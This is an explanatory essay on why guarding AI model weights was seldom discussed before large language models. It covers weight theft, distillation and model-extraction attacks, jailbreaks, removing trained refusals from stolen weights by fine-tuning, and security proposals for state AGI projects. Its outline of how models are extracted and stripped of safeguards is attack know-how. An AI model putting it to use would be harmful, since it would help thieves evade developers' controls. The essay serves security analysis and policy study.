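# Why protecting model weights was a minor theme before large language models

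## What model weights are and what it means to protect them

Model weights are the numerical parameters an AI model learns in training. They determine how the model responds to any input, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. The leading AI companies spend a great deal of money to produce them, and preventing their theft has become a standing concern in AI safety and policy.

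People have written about the risks of advanced AI for decades, but before 2020 they wrote little about weights or who might steal them. In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, Ladish and Heim (2022) called for an "extraordinary information security effort" around the most advanced AI projects. RAND (2024), an American research organization, later published a full technical report on securing weights. The earlier lack of attention is puzzling because the case for guarding weights follows quite directly from what they are.

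### From code, data and compute to a file

A language model is, in effect, a very long formula. Its source code consists of the human-written programs that define, train and run it. This code sets the architecture, meaning which numbers the computer multiplies and adds, in what order, and how many of those numbers training can adjust. The adjustable numbers are the weights. They start out random, so the model at first produces noise. The training program takes a passage from the data, has the model predict the next word, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. If *w* stands for all the weights and *L(w)* for the error, each step replaces *w* with *w* − η∇*L(w)*, where the gradient ∇*L(w)* is how the error changes as each weight changes, and η is a small step size. The program repeats this many thousands of times. Training compute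 is the total amount of calculation in all these repetitions. The result is a file of numbers, the trained weights.

OpenAI's GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), was trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. The University of Virginia's *Finding Model Size on Hugging Face* calculates a model's file size by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of bytes each one takes up. At two bytes each, 1.5 billion parameters make a file of about 3 gigabytes. (The version that anyone can download from Hugging Face's *gpt2-xl* page is 6.23 gigabytes, or roughly four bytes per parameter.) Copying the 3-gigabyte file over an ordinary connection of 100 megabits per second takes four minutes, regardless of how long the model took to train.

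Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are much larger. RAND puts their weights in the terabytes, and a single terabyte takes more than two hours to transfer on a line ten times as fast. RAND says this size helps defenders, because a large transfer is easier to notice or block. Copying the weights would still take only hours, compared with months to train the model.

### What a thief gains from each asset

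Someone who steals the weights gets a working model and avoids nearly all the work and expense of developing it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a finished model. The thief still needs chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, though the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) estimates that a single running copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips, but a service with thousands of users needs thousands of chips in specialized data centers. A small group could therefore use a stolen model without being able to build a business on it.

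A thief who steals only source code can run nothing but a model with random weights, and must supply data and compute to train it. RAND points out that code and architecture are nonetheless harder to guard than weights, because they are small enough for an engineer to remember and many more employees need to see them. Stealing training data mainly saves the labor of gathering and cleaning it, because developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, and a competitor can often collect something similar.

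Nobody can copy compute. An intruder who breaks into a data center can use its chips for a while, but the owner loses that computing time, may well notice, and can then throw the intruder out. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compares these assets by excludability, meaning how easily an owner can stop others from using them. It rates compute high, data and trained models medium, and algorithms low.

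That leaves know-how, the unpublished methods that make training work better or cost less, often called algorithmic secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts stolen weights, which give an immediate capability, with stolen methods, which can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute that a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. But a method is useful only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to apply it. Methods are also very hard to protect, because one may amount to a couple of lines of code, as Thiergart (2025) observes in *Security*.

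Model weights are unusual in being expensive to produce but nearly free to copy. They differ from computing hardware, which is also expensive but hard to move, and from know-how, which is easy to pass on but of little use to a thief without chips.

### Theft, open release, replication and extraction

In a theft, someone copies the weights without permission. The developer keeps its own file and may notice nothing.

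In an open release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, as OpenAI eventually did with the full GPT-2. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, stresses that a developer cannot undo this. A website can delete the file, but people who have already downloaded it can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol built so that no single party controls it. Guarding the remaining copies of an openly released model achieves nothing, so RAND leaves these models out of its study.

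Replication means training a similar model from scratch, using published descriptions and one's own data and compute. Securing the original weights does not prevent this, although the cost of training stops some groups. The first groups to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had a lot of compute or large grants from organizations that did. When OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2, it acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the results anyway. How much a developer gains by protecting its weights therefore depends heavily on how long its rivals would need to train an equivalent model.

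Model extraction works through ordinary queries to a model. As *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) formally describes it, an attacker sends a model *M* as many queries *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ as the budget allows, stores each query with its answer *M(x*ᵢ*)*, and trains a new model on the pairs. This is also called distillation; as Brundage explains in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the attacker trains on the model's outputs without accessing its weights. The resulting imitation is often partial. *JudgeStealer* (2026) cites an attack called Model Leeching, which transferred ChatGPT's behavior on a particular task to a much smaller model. It treats the recovery of actual weights through queries as a separate kind of attack, and its example involves only one layer of a language model, far less than the full set of weights.

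*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) traces research on extraction back to 2016, so computer scientists were already studying how to steal models, mostly image classifiers, while writers on AI risk were paying weights little attention. Extraction is also the form of copying that American companies and officials now worry about most visibly. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but competitors can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which is much harder to prevent.

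### Why withholding a model depends on secrecy

A developer that considers a model too dangerous to publish can keep it in-house or offer API access, in which users send queries to the company's servers and get answers back but never receive the weights. API access lets the developer watch for misuse, block requests and close accounts. These controls are imperfect, because users find "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and NTIA concedes that closed models are vulnerable to them too. But the developer can respond to a jailbreak, because every user has to go through its servers.

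Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, described the consequences of weight theft in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Monitoring the API no longer matters, because the thief runs the model elsewhere. The refusals that the developer trained into the model do not matter much either, because the thief can remove them by fine-tuning, a further and far cheaper round of training. Theft therefore has the effect of an open release to one recipient, whom the developer did not choose and may not know about.

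Nevo also used an example to show how fragile the secrecy is. Suppose fifty employees can read the weights, and the company is 98% sure that each of them won't leak the file. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them leaks it is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The figures are illustrative, but they show that trusting individuals is not enough to keep the weights secret once many people have access.

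Anyone who recommends withholding a dangerous model is therefore relying on somebody to keep its weights secret, even if the recommendation doesn't mention security. Secrecy matters less when the model can do little harm, since theft is then a commercial problem, or when others can build an equivalent within months, since secrecy delays access only by those months. RAND accordingly tells developers to consider both a model's capabilities and whether people can already get comparable models elsewhere.

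### Takeoff, decisive strategic advantage and the scaling hypothesis

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years. The usual argument for a fast takeoff is that an AI able to do AI research could improve itself or design its successor, with each improvement speeding up the next. The speed determines how long people have to react and how long any one version of a system stays close to the most advanced.

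The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead so great that whoever holds it, whether a state, a company or an AI system, could dominate the world completely. The advantage depends on the progress of rivals as well as the leader, so a system that would give its owner such an advantage over rivals ten years behind might not do so over rivals a month behind. Ladish and Heim note that a state that believes AI is strategically decisive has a motive to spy on the companies building it, even if the belief is mistaken.

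The scaling hypothesis is the claim that existing methods will yield much more capable AI if developers make models, datasets and training compute large enough. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of the field, gave historical evidence for it in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", arguing that simple methods with more compute had repeatedly beaten systems that relied on knowledge researchers had built in by hand. Scaling laws, which relate a model's error to the resources used to make it, added quantitative support. In the simplest form, the error falls as a power of compute, *L* = *aC*^(−α), so each doubling of compute *C* shrinks the error by the same proportion. The hypothesis goes further than these laws, which predict error on the training task, such as guessing the next word. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, they do not reliably predict performance on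 a particular practical task. If the hypothesis holds, much of the value of an AI project ends up in expensive files of weights, but if progress depends on a missing insight, a thief would have more reason to steal that insight.

### Explaining the neglect and justifying it

Writers before 2020 may have worried about theft but chosen not to publish their concerns. They may have expected a single project, probably a government's, to build the AI that mattered, or thought that ideas and code were the things worth guarding. They may have expected AI to improve too fast for a stolen copy to matter much. Or they may have thought that any competent group could cheaply rebuild the models of their day. Different people may have had different reasons, and one person could have had several. For example, someone who expected a secret government project could easily have expected AI to improve that fast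 as well. Only some combinations are hard to attribute to one person, since someone who kept quiet about theft out of caution had not overlooked it.

None of this shows that the neglect was reasonable, because a belief can explain why someone ignored a problem without justifying it. If writers passed over weights because models were cheap to rebuild, they were justified only if they had good reason to expect that models would stay cheap, or that they would have enough warning to build defenses once that changed. RAND estimates that the measures needed against the most capable attackers could take around five years to develop and put in place, so the warning would have to be long.

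## The view that the concern existed but was rarely published

People who studied advanced AI before 2020 may have worried about theft without publishing their concerns, in which case a search of their papers would miss them. Researchers in a small field can discuss a danger for years in person and in circulated drafts before anyone publishes anything about it, and those who understand it best may prefer to keep quiet. The best evidence for this view is a 2019 essay about careers, together with a list of requirements for AI projects written in 2017 and released in 2022.

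### The "common view" of 2019

In *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019), Zabel and Muehlhauser explained why people worried about global catastrophic risks (GCRs) might train as security specialists. Both worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funded organizations concerned with AI risk, but they were not stating its official position. They expected states and other attackers to target leading AI projects with increasingly sophisticated and well-funded cyberattacks to steal "AI-related intellectual property".

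They thought theft would raise the risk of catastrophe in two ways. A malicious or careless group would be more likely to be the first to deploy transformative AI (AI that could change the world profoundly) or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people across most intellectual work. Theft could also intensify races between developers, who would then leave too little time before deployment for testing and for alignment research, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. In a footnote, they added that the leaders of a project with a comfortable lead will be more willing to spend time on safety checks if they are confident that nobody will steal the technology in the meantime.

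Zabel and Muehlhauser added that, as far as they knew, this was "a common view" among people who had studied AGI alignment and strategy for several years, though those people disagreed about the details and about how large the various risks were. This sentence is the best evidence that the concern existed but was rarely published. They wrote it in 2019, so hindsight can't have influenced it, and their work brought them into contact with much of the field. They also thanked staff at OpenAI and several research institutes for feedback, along with Jeffrey Ladish, who three years later co-wrote the call for an "extraordinary information security effort". If the claim had been badly wrong, one of these readers would probably have objected. But Zabel and Muehlhauser were trying to recruit people, which gave them some reason to stress agreement, and a view can be common among a few dozen people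 but little known outside that group.

Open Philanthropy had also acted on the concern. In February 2018 it began looking for a full-time security expert to help the organizations it funded, and sixteen months later it still hadn't found one. Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that work on catastrophic risks could then use about 3 to 15 security experts, mostly in AI-related roles. They thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 within ten years, and at least plausible that it would exceed 75 if AI projects grew and attacks on them became much more intense and sophisticated.

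A demand for up to fifteen security experts was small in absolute terms but substantial relative to the size of the field. In 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe described the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, one of the main groups working on long-term AI policy, as "almost a dozen" people.

### What Yudkowsky wanted to keep secret

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists requirements for a good AGI project. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, wrote it after an AI researcher asked him what such a project would look like. MIRI's editors date the text to November 2017, though it appeared on the discussion site LessWrong on 30 May 2022. The earlier date is credible because *MIRI's 2017 Fundraiser*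 (MIRI, 2017), published in December 2017, includes almost the same list in one sentence, with "strong opsec" (operational security) among the requirements.

Opsec is short for operational security, which here means stopping outsiders from obtaining a project's secrets. Yudkowsky graded it by level. The lowest level keeps strangers from wandering through the building. At the next, the project encrypts its material, members of its closed research group sign confidentiality agreements, and an amateur can't steal anything. He called a project's security "adequate" only if a major government would need an exceptional effort to steal from it unnoticed. Such a project would screen every member as governments do for security clearances, and would keep its AGI code in a guarded server room with no connection to outside networks, rather than on rented cloud servers. He ranked military-grade security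 higher still, but doubted that anyone could seek it without doing harm, because he did not expect the institutions able to provide it to have trustworthy leaders or good intentions.

Yudkowsky mainly wanted to protect code. He required the project to prevent the spread of its code, or of any information that would let someone recreate it within about a year, and he named Russian intelligence agencies as possible thieves. He also set a separate requirement, which he called closure, that the project's members be willing not to share code, architecture, lessons learned and some ideas with the wider research community.

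His reason was that he expected a project to have a working AGI for at least a year before it could safely use the system to stop others from building a dangerous one. During that year, anyone with the code could remove its safeguards, run it at full power and destroy the world. If several governments obtained the code, he thought they would fear one another and at least one would probably misjudge the danger. Even a leak of key ideas and architectural lessons might let a careless group build a dangerous AGI with a tenth of the labor.

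The text does not mention weights, but the argument fits them well, since a thief can strip the safeguards from stolen weights too. Yudkowsky also treated a running AGI as part of the intellectual property that a trustworthy leadership must control, and he wanted technical staff to be able to erase the disks if the board suddenly decided to release the AI to everyone. He evidently saw that the finished system could leak, as could the knowledge of how to build it.

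### Why so little reached print

Few people were in a position to write about the concern. In his 2017 careers guide, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, Brundage estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy dealt with highly capable future systems. His nearly complete list of places doing serious long-term research has eight entries. MIRI's total budget for 2017 was about $1.9 million.

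These groups also published slowly. Brundage advised newcomers to talk to people in the field because much of the analysis had not yet appeared in print, and MIRI admitted in its fundraising appeal that it had not written up much of its strategic thinking in detail. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), Flynn, who managed the AI strategy program at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reported a wide consensus that it was too early to propose concrete policies beyond a few robust recommendations. He later marked the post as no longer endorsed. Anyone who accepted the consensus would have hesitated to publish detailed advice on many topics, including security.

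Hardly any of these people were security specialists. Brundage wrote that experts in security, intelligence and national security were underrepresented in AI policy, and Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote that such experts were hard to attract. Senior professionals told Zabel and Muehlhauser that it was a "seller's market", where the best candidates could choose among jobs running large teams on interesting projects, for six or seven figures a year. A specialist paid $1 million would have taken more than half of MIRI's 2017 budget.

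Open Philanthropy could probably have afforded such a salary, but the job was hard to fill for other reasons. It carried less prestige than a post at a large technology company and matched no standard job title. The person would have to think through unfamiliar threats, possibly including attacks by states, then design partly custom defenses for several organizations and perhaps train their staff. Open Philanthropy tried a few consultants, but they did not meet its needs. A commenter on the essay had found it no harder than usual to hire consultants for ordinary tasks, such as securing cloud servers, at rates that might exceed $200 an hour. Open Philanthropy needed someone for a more unusual role, and without an expert it already trusted, it struggled to judge the candidates. It also feared that the organizations it funded would feel obliged to accept whomever it hired.

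This shortage probably held back publication too. Open Philanthropy wanted its expert to assess which security measures were feasible and how well they would deter attackers, and to help build a field of specialists. Technical reports come from this kind of work, and the post was empty for those sixteen months.

Reluctance to discuss vulnerabilities in public may also have mattered, since a detailed account of how to steal from an AI project helps attackers as well as defenders. Zabel and Muehlhauser were especially cautious about hiring anyone who would learn the weaknesses of sensitive systems. They said explicitly that fear of informing attackers made important risks harder to study in biosecurity, but they did not say the same about AI.

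MIRI's conduct is the nearest equivalent. In its 2017 appeal it promised to say more about what an adequate project needed. When a reader later asked about this, MIRI's Rob Bensinger replied, in a comment on *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, that some of the topics were "reasonably sensitive" and that MIRI had repeatedly failed to find wording it was comfortable publishing. In 2022 he wrote similarly under Yudkowsky's post that staff had long wanted to release the text but never managed a revision they liked. The text's blunt judgments of Elon Musk, Google's Larry Page and the leading AI companies seem a likelier cause of the hesitation than security, since little in it would help an intruder, though Bensinger did not say so.

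MIRI went further in November 2018, when it decided to keep most of its new research internal by default. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called it the first prominent research organization to stop publishing all its findings openly, and noted that OpenAI's charter also expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce publication. So some people in the field had become comfortable with secrecy. But MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) doesn't list theft as a reason for it. The reasons it gives are that MIRI's ideas might help others build more capable AI, that its researchers think more freely in private, and that explaining half-finished work takes time. Like Bostrom's paper on openness in AI development, the update is about what to disclose, which is a different problem from preventing the theft of what is kept secret.

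### A real concern, but a small one

Private concern could explain almost any silence, so this view needs evidence from what people did. Fear of helping attackers is a good reason to omit technical details, but people could have omitted them and still raised the subject. Zabel and Muehlhauser revealed no vulnerabilities when they wrote that AI projects would need protection from state hackers, and others could have written the same essay years earlier.

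The reaction to the essay suggests that the idea was new to many readers. It won first place and $999 in a monthly contest run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports the movement of people trying to do the most good with their money and careers. In the discussion under CEA's *EA Forum Prize winners for June 2019* (2019), a judge said they liked career profiles that pointed to opportunities few people had considered. A critic thought the essay was important as an organization's announcement but saw little intellectual progress in it. Both responses would be surprising if the field had been working on the problem for years without publishing.

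The practical commitment was small even for a small field. The essay documents one unfilled vacancy and some consultants who did not work out. The estimate of 3 to 15 people refers to how many were needed, not how many were already employed, and it covers all catastrophic risks. When a reader asked why some people advised against careers in information security, one author recalled doubts about how many high-impact jobs there would be in the next couple of decades. The author expected a substantial number, but probably fewer than in AI policy.

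Theft also did not become a separate research topic. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) tried to give a comprehensive list of the questions that could prove pivotal for governing advanced AI. The table of contents has headings on surveillance, inequality, public opinion and races between developers, but none on theft or information security. The nearest is "Control, Closing, and Securitization". Dafoe thanked Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky in his acknowledgments, so he knew people who held the concern. Brundage's careers guide includes questions about computer security, but these are about whether AI will help hackers find vulnerabilities and whether it will help defenders as much. Flynn's list of the expertise that AI strategy most needed included Chinese politics, law and forecasting, but not information security.

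Flynn's endnotes also complicate the claim that there was a common view. He had heard thoughtful people tentatively suggest that weaker cybersecurity might be good, though he found the idea very counterintuitive and stressed that nobody held it firmly. These conversations show that people discussed security in private more than they wrote about it, as this explanation requires, but also that at least some of them had not decided whether stronger security was desirable.

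Yudkowsky was surely convinced that security mattered, and his standard for it was demanding. But it was one of his six requirements, and he thought the hardest was what he called the alignment mindset, a deep understanding of how AI systems can go wrong, which he believed almost no one had. Someone with those priorities would spend little time writing about security.

The private concern therefore looks real but minor. It can explain some of the missing papers, because a few people who worried about theft were busy, cautious or unable to find expert help, but it doesn't show that the field gave theft much priority.

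### Theft in general and weights in particular

Even if everyone in the field had worried about theft, they may not have worried about weights in particular. "AI-related intellectual property" covers source code, training data, unpublished methods and trained models, and Zabel and Muehlhauser did not say which they thought attackers would want most. What attackers want most affects how a company should spend its security budget, because restricting access to a large file and watching for transfers protects weights but does little to protect methods that employees know.

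Yudkowsky's disconnected server room would have protected weights along with code, so a project that followed his list would have been fairly well prepared even if it had never considered weights separately. But MIRI said in December 2017 that no existing project met all its requirements. A company with limited money for security has to decide what to protect first, and a general worry about theft gives it little help in deciding.

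Even a close study of AI espionage could concentrate on know-how. *Nuclear espionage and AI governance*, which draws on research from 2021, looks for lessons in the Soviet theft of American bomb designs. It discusses what spies might take from an AI project, including ideas about algorithms, ways of handling data, engineering details and experienced researchers' sense of which directions are promising. It also argues that if the scaling hypothesis is true, stealing abstract ideas about algorithms would probably matter little. It then turns to the theft of ideas about data and about how to assemble enough computing power, although the same hypothesis implies that much of a project's value would lie in the trained model.

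## The expectation that one project, probably a government's, would build decisive AI

Some writers on advanced AI before 2020 expected a single project to build the decisive system, and thought a government would either run that project or seize it. Anyone who expected this had two reasons to give weight security little attention. A government that built AI the way it builds weapons would already have security clearances, guarded sites, classified networks and counterintelligence officers, so an outside researcher would have little to add. And if no other project came close, no rival seemed well placed to use a stolen copy. A researcher who believed both could sensibly have worked on another problem, such as how to control the AI.

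Writers of the time stated this expectation openly, but they did not say it was why they paid little attention to theft. The link is an inference and has to be judged on its plausibility.

### An "AI Manhattan Project"

In a 2011 abstract for the book *Singularity Hypotheses*, Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) and Stuart Armstrong of the company InhibOx compared a race to build advanced AI with the race to build nuclear weapons. They began with the idea of an intelligence explosion, the self-accelerating progress behind a fast takeoff.

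They worried mainly about a sudden jump in the speed of invention. In their scenario, a government sets up an "AI Manhattan Project", is the only one with advanced AI for months or even years, and uses that lead to start an intelligence explosion. Rivals who were only months behind could end up many generations of technology behind, and the leader might then be able to disarm even a nuclear power safely. Drones and other automated weapons worried them less, because a country that lags slightly in those can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

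Shulman and Armstrong used the history of nuclear weapons to judge whether a lead of months or years was realistic. The first five nuclear powers held their first tests in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, at intervals of three to eight years. With gaps like these and a large enough speedup, the leading state could make its monopoly permanent far more easily than the United States could have kept its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. They concluded that states would have strong incentives to push AI research forward and "to ensure government control over systems capable of producing an intelligence explosion".

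Their competitors are all states. A reader commenting under the abstract asked whether a corporate arms race was also worth considering, and mentioned IBM's work on simulating the brain.

### Why Tomasik expected governments to take over

In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), Brian Tomasik of the Foundational Research Institute argued more directly that private companies would not keep control of AI. He thought that AI threatened national security and that the militaries of powerful countries would have to be "very naive" to leave it in private hands indefinitely. He expected the US military to eventually seize the work of a company such as Google or Facebook, unless the military already had a more advanced secret project. He admitted that the US government as a whole was slow and rather incompetent with computers, but he thought some agencies were at the cutting edge, including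 the NSA, which intercepts communications, and DARPA, which funds military research. He also cited the government's record with the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

Tomasik revised the essay until 2016 and added a supporting quotation from Sam Altman. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, published shortly before OpenAI's founding, Altman (2015) wrote that governments were "likely to out-resource any private company" once they took superhuman AI seriously. He said this in passing, while proposing that regulators monitor companies. He noted that governments had classified privately developed knowledge before, as with SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. Altman also suggested that beyond a certain point developers might have to work on airgapped computers, which have no connection to outside networks. Airgapping would have made the weights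 much harder to steal, but he proposed it only as a precaution against accidents.

Tomasik allowed for three situations in which private AI might escape nationalization:

- AI might improve so suddenly that nobody saw it coming.
- The developers might stay hidden for long enough, though better government surveillance would make this harder.
- They might move to a "safe haven" country that would leave them alone, though he suspected that other countries would prevent this, as they try to suppress terrorism.

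The essay first appeared on LessWrong as *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*. A commenter there added a fourth possibility, that governments might overlook AI's potential until it was too late because most of them were "still in the process of noticing the internet".

In all these situations a private group has extremely powerful AI and no state to protect it. A group hiding from its own government would need better secrecy than almost any company has. Tomasik, who was writing about arms races and cooperation, did not discuss how such a group would protect its system from theft. He also hedged his main conclusion, writing that governments would ultimately control AI development "or at least partner closely with Google". In a partnership the weights might well stay on Google's computers, guarded by Google's staff.

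### Does state control bring secrecy?

Shulman and Armstrong's own example shows that a secret government project can leak to its main rival. They note that the Soviet test of 1949 "benefited from extensive espionage and infiltration of the Manhattan Project". The United States still had a four-year lead, but the theft of a model's weights might not leave one. A spy with bomb designs must still find a way to make the bomb, whereas a spy with a model's weights already has the finished product and needs only the hardware to run it.

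Government control can also be much looser than running a guarded laboratory. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes a broader version of Tomasik's claim, that governments have taken authority over every dual-use technology that materially changes the power of states. One of its examples is telecommunications, which private companies built and governments later regulated, requiring the companies to provide access for national security purposes. Such access serves the government's own needs and does little to keep foreign spies out. Harris and Harris (2025) report in *America's Superintelligence Project* that Chinese state hackers have infiltrated major US broadband providers.

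Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI spent a year studying how the United States could run and protect a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals and AI researchers. They favor much stronger state involvement, which makes their account of the obstacles more convincing. A national project would have to buy much of its equipment from the suppliers companies use now. China makes many of the electrical components, and a single Taiwanese firm makes 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server and keep running when it is switched off. An intruder who controls these chips has privileged access to the server.

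The project would also need staff quickly, and Harris and Harris consider the official clearance process too slow to be practical. They suggest that private background checks could vet people better and faster. Most of the energy, defense and national security specialists they spoke to, including some inside government, doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day. Harris and Harris therefore expect a partnership with the existing AI companies, which would bring in people used to much weaker security.

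A state has advantages that a company lacks, such as classified intelligence about who is planning an attack. But someone has to decide to use them and pay for them, and new facilities take years to build. People could also doubt the state and still care about security. Yudkowsky, for example, did both.

### Would a rival have any use for a stolen copy?

The idea that a unique project has nothing to fear from thieves fits badly with a race. Shulman and Armstrong described a race in which rivals might be only months behind, and wrote that AI research needs only skilled researchers and computing hardware. Rivals with both could probably run a stolen system and perhaps improve it.

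A long lead gives a rival more reason to steal. A state that is years behind can gain those years by copying the leader's model, provided it has enough chips to run it, while a state whose own model is nearly as good gains little. Having no close competitor protects the leader only if nobody else has suitable hardware, or if the leader can use its AI decisively before a thief can do anything with the copy. The second condition depends on the speed of takeoff and has little to do with who owns the project.

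Writers may have worried less about theft because they imagined a project so small that it might have been able to keep its secrets. In the LessWrong discussion, James Miller quoted scenarios from his book *Singularity Rising*, in which American presidents address their generals. One president has ordered the CIA to penetrate China's AI program but has little hope of success, because it consists of "only twenty software engineers". The president expects Chinese spies to fail too, because the American program is also small. In another scenario, American spies do find the Chinese program, because it is large. Miller had therefore considered espionage, and had a reason to expect it to fail against a small project. Another commenter imagined governments secretly building AI with "a few programmers in a few rooms".

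Recent writers assume the project would be enormous. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a state racing for superintelligence would run a serious risk of war unless its rivals failed to see what was at stake, did not know about the project, or believed they could still win. They consider secrecy "likely impossible given the scale required". If superintelligence promised a decisive military advantage, rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and consider espionage and even military action justified.

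Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reach a similar conclusion about what they call the "Monopoly strategy", in which one government-led project tries to get far ahead of everyone else. Satellites could easily spot the facility, and rivals would try to stop the project. They might start by spying on it, then use insiders or hackers to sabotage the training, and finally attack the data centers. Hendrycks and his colleagues think this threat could keep the peace by deterring states from any bid for dominance that others could disable. Their strategy therefore relies on states' ability to spy on one another, but it also calls for strong information security to keep the weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

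Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether merging the Western projects into one would make theft less likely. A merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money and better access to government expertise. But it would be a more attractive target, so attacks might be more serious and come sooner, before the defenses were ready. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate projects combined.

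Suppose three companies each have an independent 20% chance of having their weights stolen. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A single project is safer by this measure if its own risk is below 49%, but a thief who succeeded would get the most advanced model in existence. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, finds the overall effect of centralization unclear. It thinks centralization is more likely to stop weaker thieves than China, which would have the means and a stronger motive.

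### What the expectation does explain

Although the inference is weak, the expectation can explain the narrower fact that hardly anyone before 2019 asked what a company with ordinary corporate security should do if it had a model that foreign intelligence services wanted. Anyone who shared Tomasik's view would have seen this as a temporary problem at most, because they expected the military to take over before it became serious. Yudkowsky's ideal project also left out ordinary companies, though Zabel and Muehlhauser's 2019 essay came closer to addressing them.

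Tomasik gave no date for the takeover. A company could train a valuable model years before a government noticed, and a thief could copy it in the meantime. Even someone sure the state would eventually step in had reason to ask who would guard the weights until then.

Bostrom (2025) wrote in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that no national government was publicly known to operate a frontier AGI effort, and that private companies were leading. He would prefer that AGI development stay private, with shares open to investors around the world and commitments by the US government not to nationalize the developer. The government could still require vetting of technical staff and procedures against espionage. Forethought likewise thinks the US government could provide strong security to several private projects, or require it of them. A state can therefore protect weights without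 owning the company that trained them, but people who expected nationalization had little reason to work out how a state could do this.

### Later proposals put security at the center

The idea of a state project is popular again. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A few months later the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), which criticizes the comparison. *Sam Altman wonders* (Cassel) reports that in March 2026 Altman said it had seemed to him "for a long time" that it might be better if building AGI were a government project.

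Unlike Tomasik, recent supporters of a state project often give preventing theft as a reason for it. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that US national security agencies would become involved by 2027 or 2028. An online summary of the essay lists better security and preventing theft among his reasons for expecting nationalization.

Harris and Harris go furthest, arguing that the United States has no real lead over China until it secures its AI companies. Insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. They say a national project would have to delay China's progress and protect American research from theft before pushing ahead toward superintelligence, because any earlier advance might help China as much as the United States. They want new data centers with security designed in from the start,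 because teams studying existing ones had preliminarily concluded that those could not be made secure enough.

Sabotage could also lead to theft. Former special forces operators described one attack that could disable a $2 billion data center for six months or more at a cost of $20,000 to $30,000. If the country were in a race, the project would then have to stop or move its work to a building not designed to keep out state spies. Protecting the weights during a race therefore includes protecting the data center from physical attack.

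In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how the US government could centralize AI development more safely, without taking a position on whether it should. She warns that a careless or insecure project could damage national security more than leaving things as they are. Her design includes a geopolitics division with a detailed plan for responding if someone steals the weights. She also points out that a thief could take a model before any public release, while the project is using it only internally.

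Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, part of *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), proposes a coalition of nine founding countries led by the United States. It defines a "secure" model as one that even a state-level cyberattack could not steal, and lists easier protection of the weights among the benefits of a monopoly. The project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts of them among the founding members, perhaps with Shamir's secret sharing. To share a secret number *s*, such as an encryption key, the owner picks a random polynomial *f(x)* = *s* + *a*₁*x* + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*ᵏ⁻¹ and gives each member one point on its curve. Any *k* members can combine their points to recover *s*, but *k* − 1 members learn nothing about it, provided the arithmetic uses a finite set of numbers. Sharing the key this way protects stored weights, but the project must still decrypt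 them to run the model in the usual way, so it needs other defenses for the copies in use.

The proposal also includes incentives against theft. Countries outside the project would receive a share of its profits and could buy access to some of its models, but would lose these benefits if they carried out cyberattacks against members.

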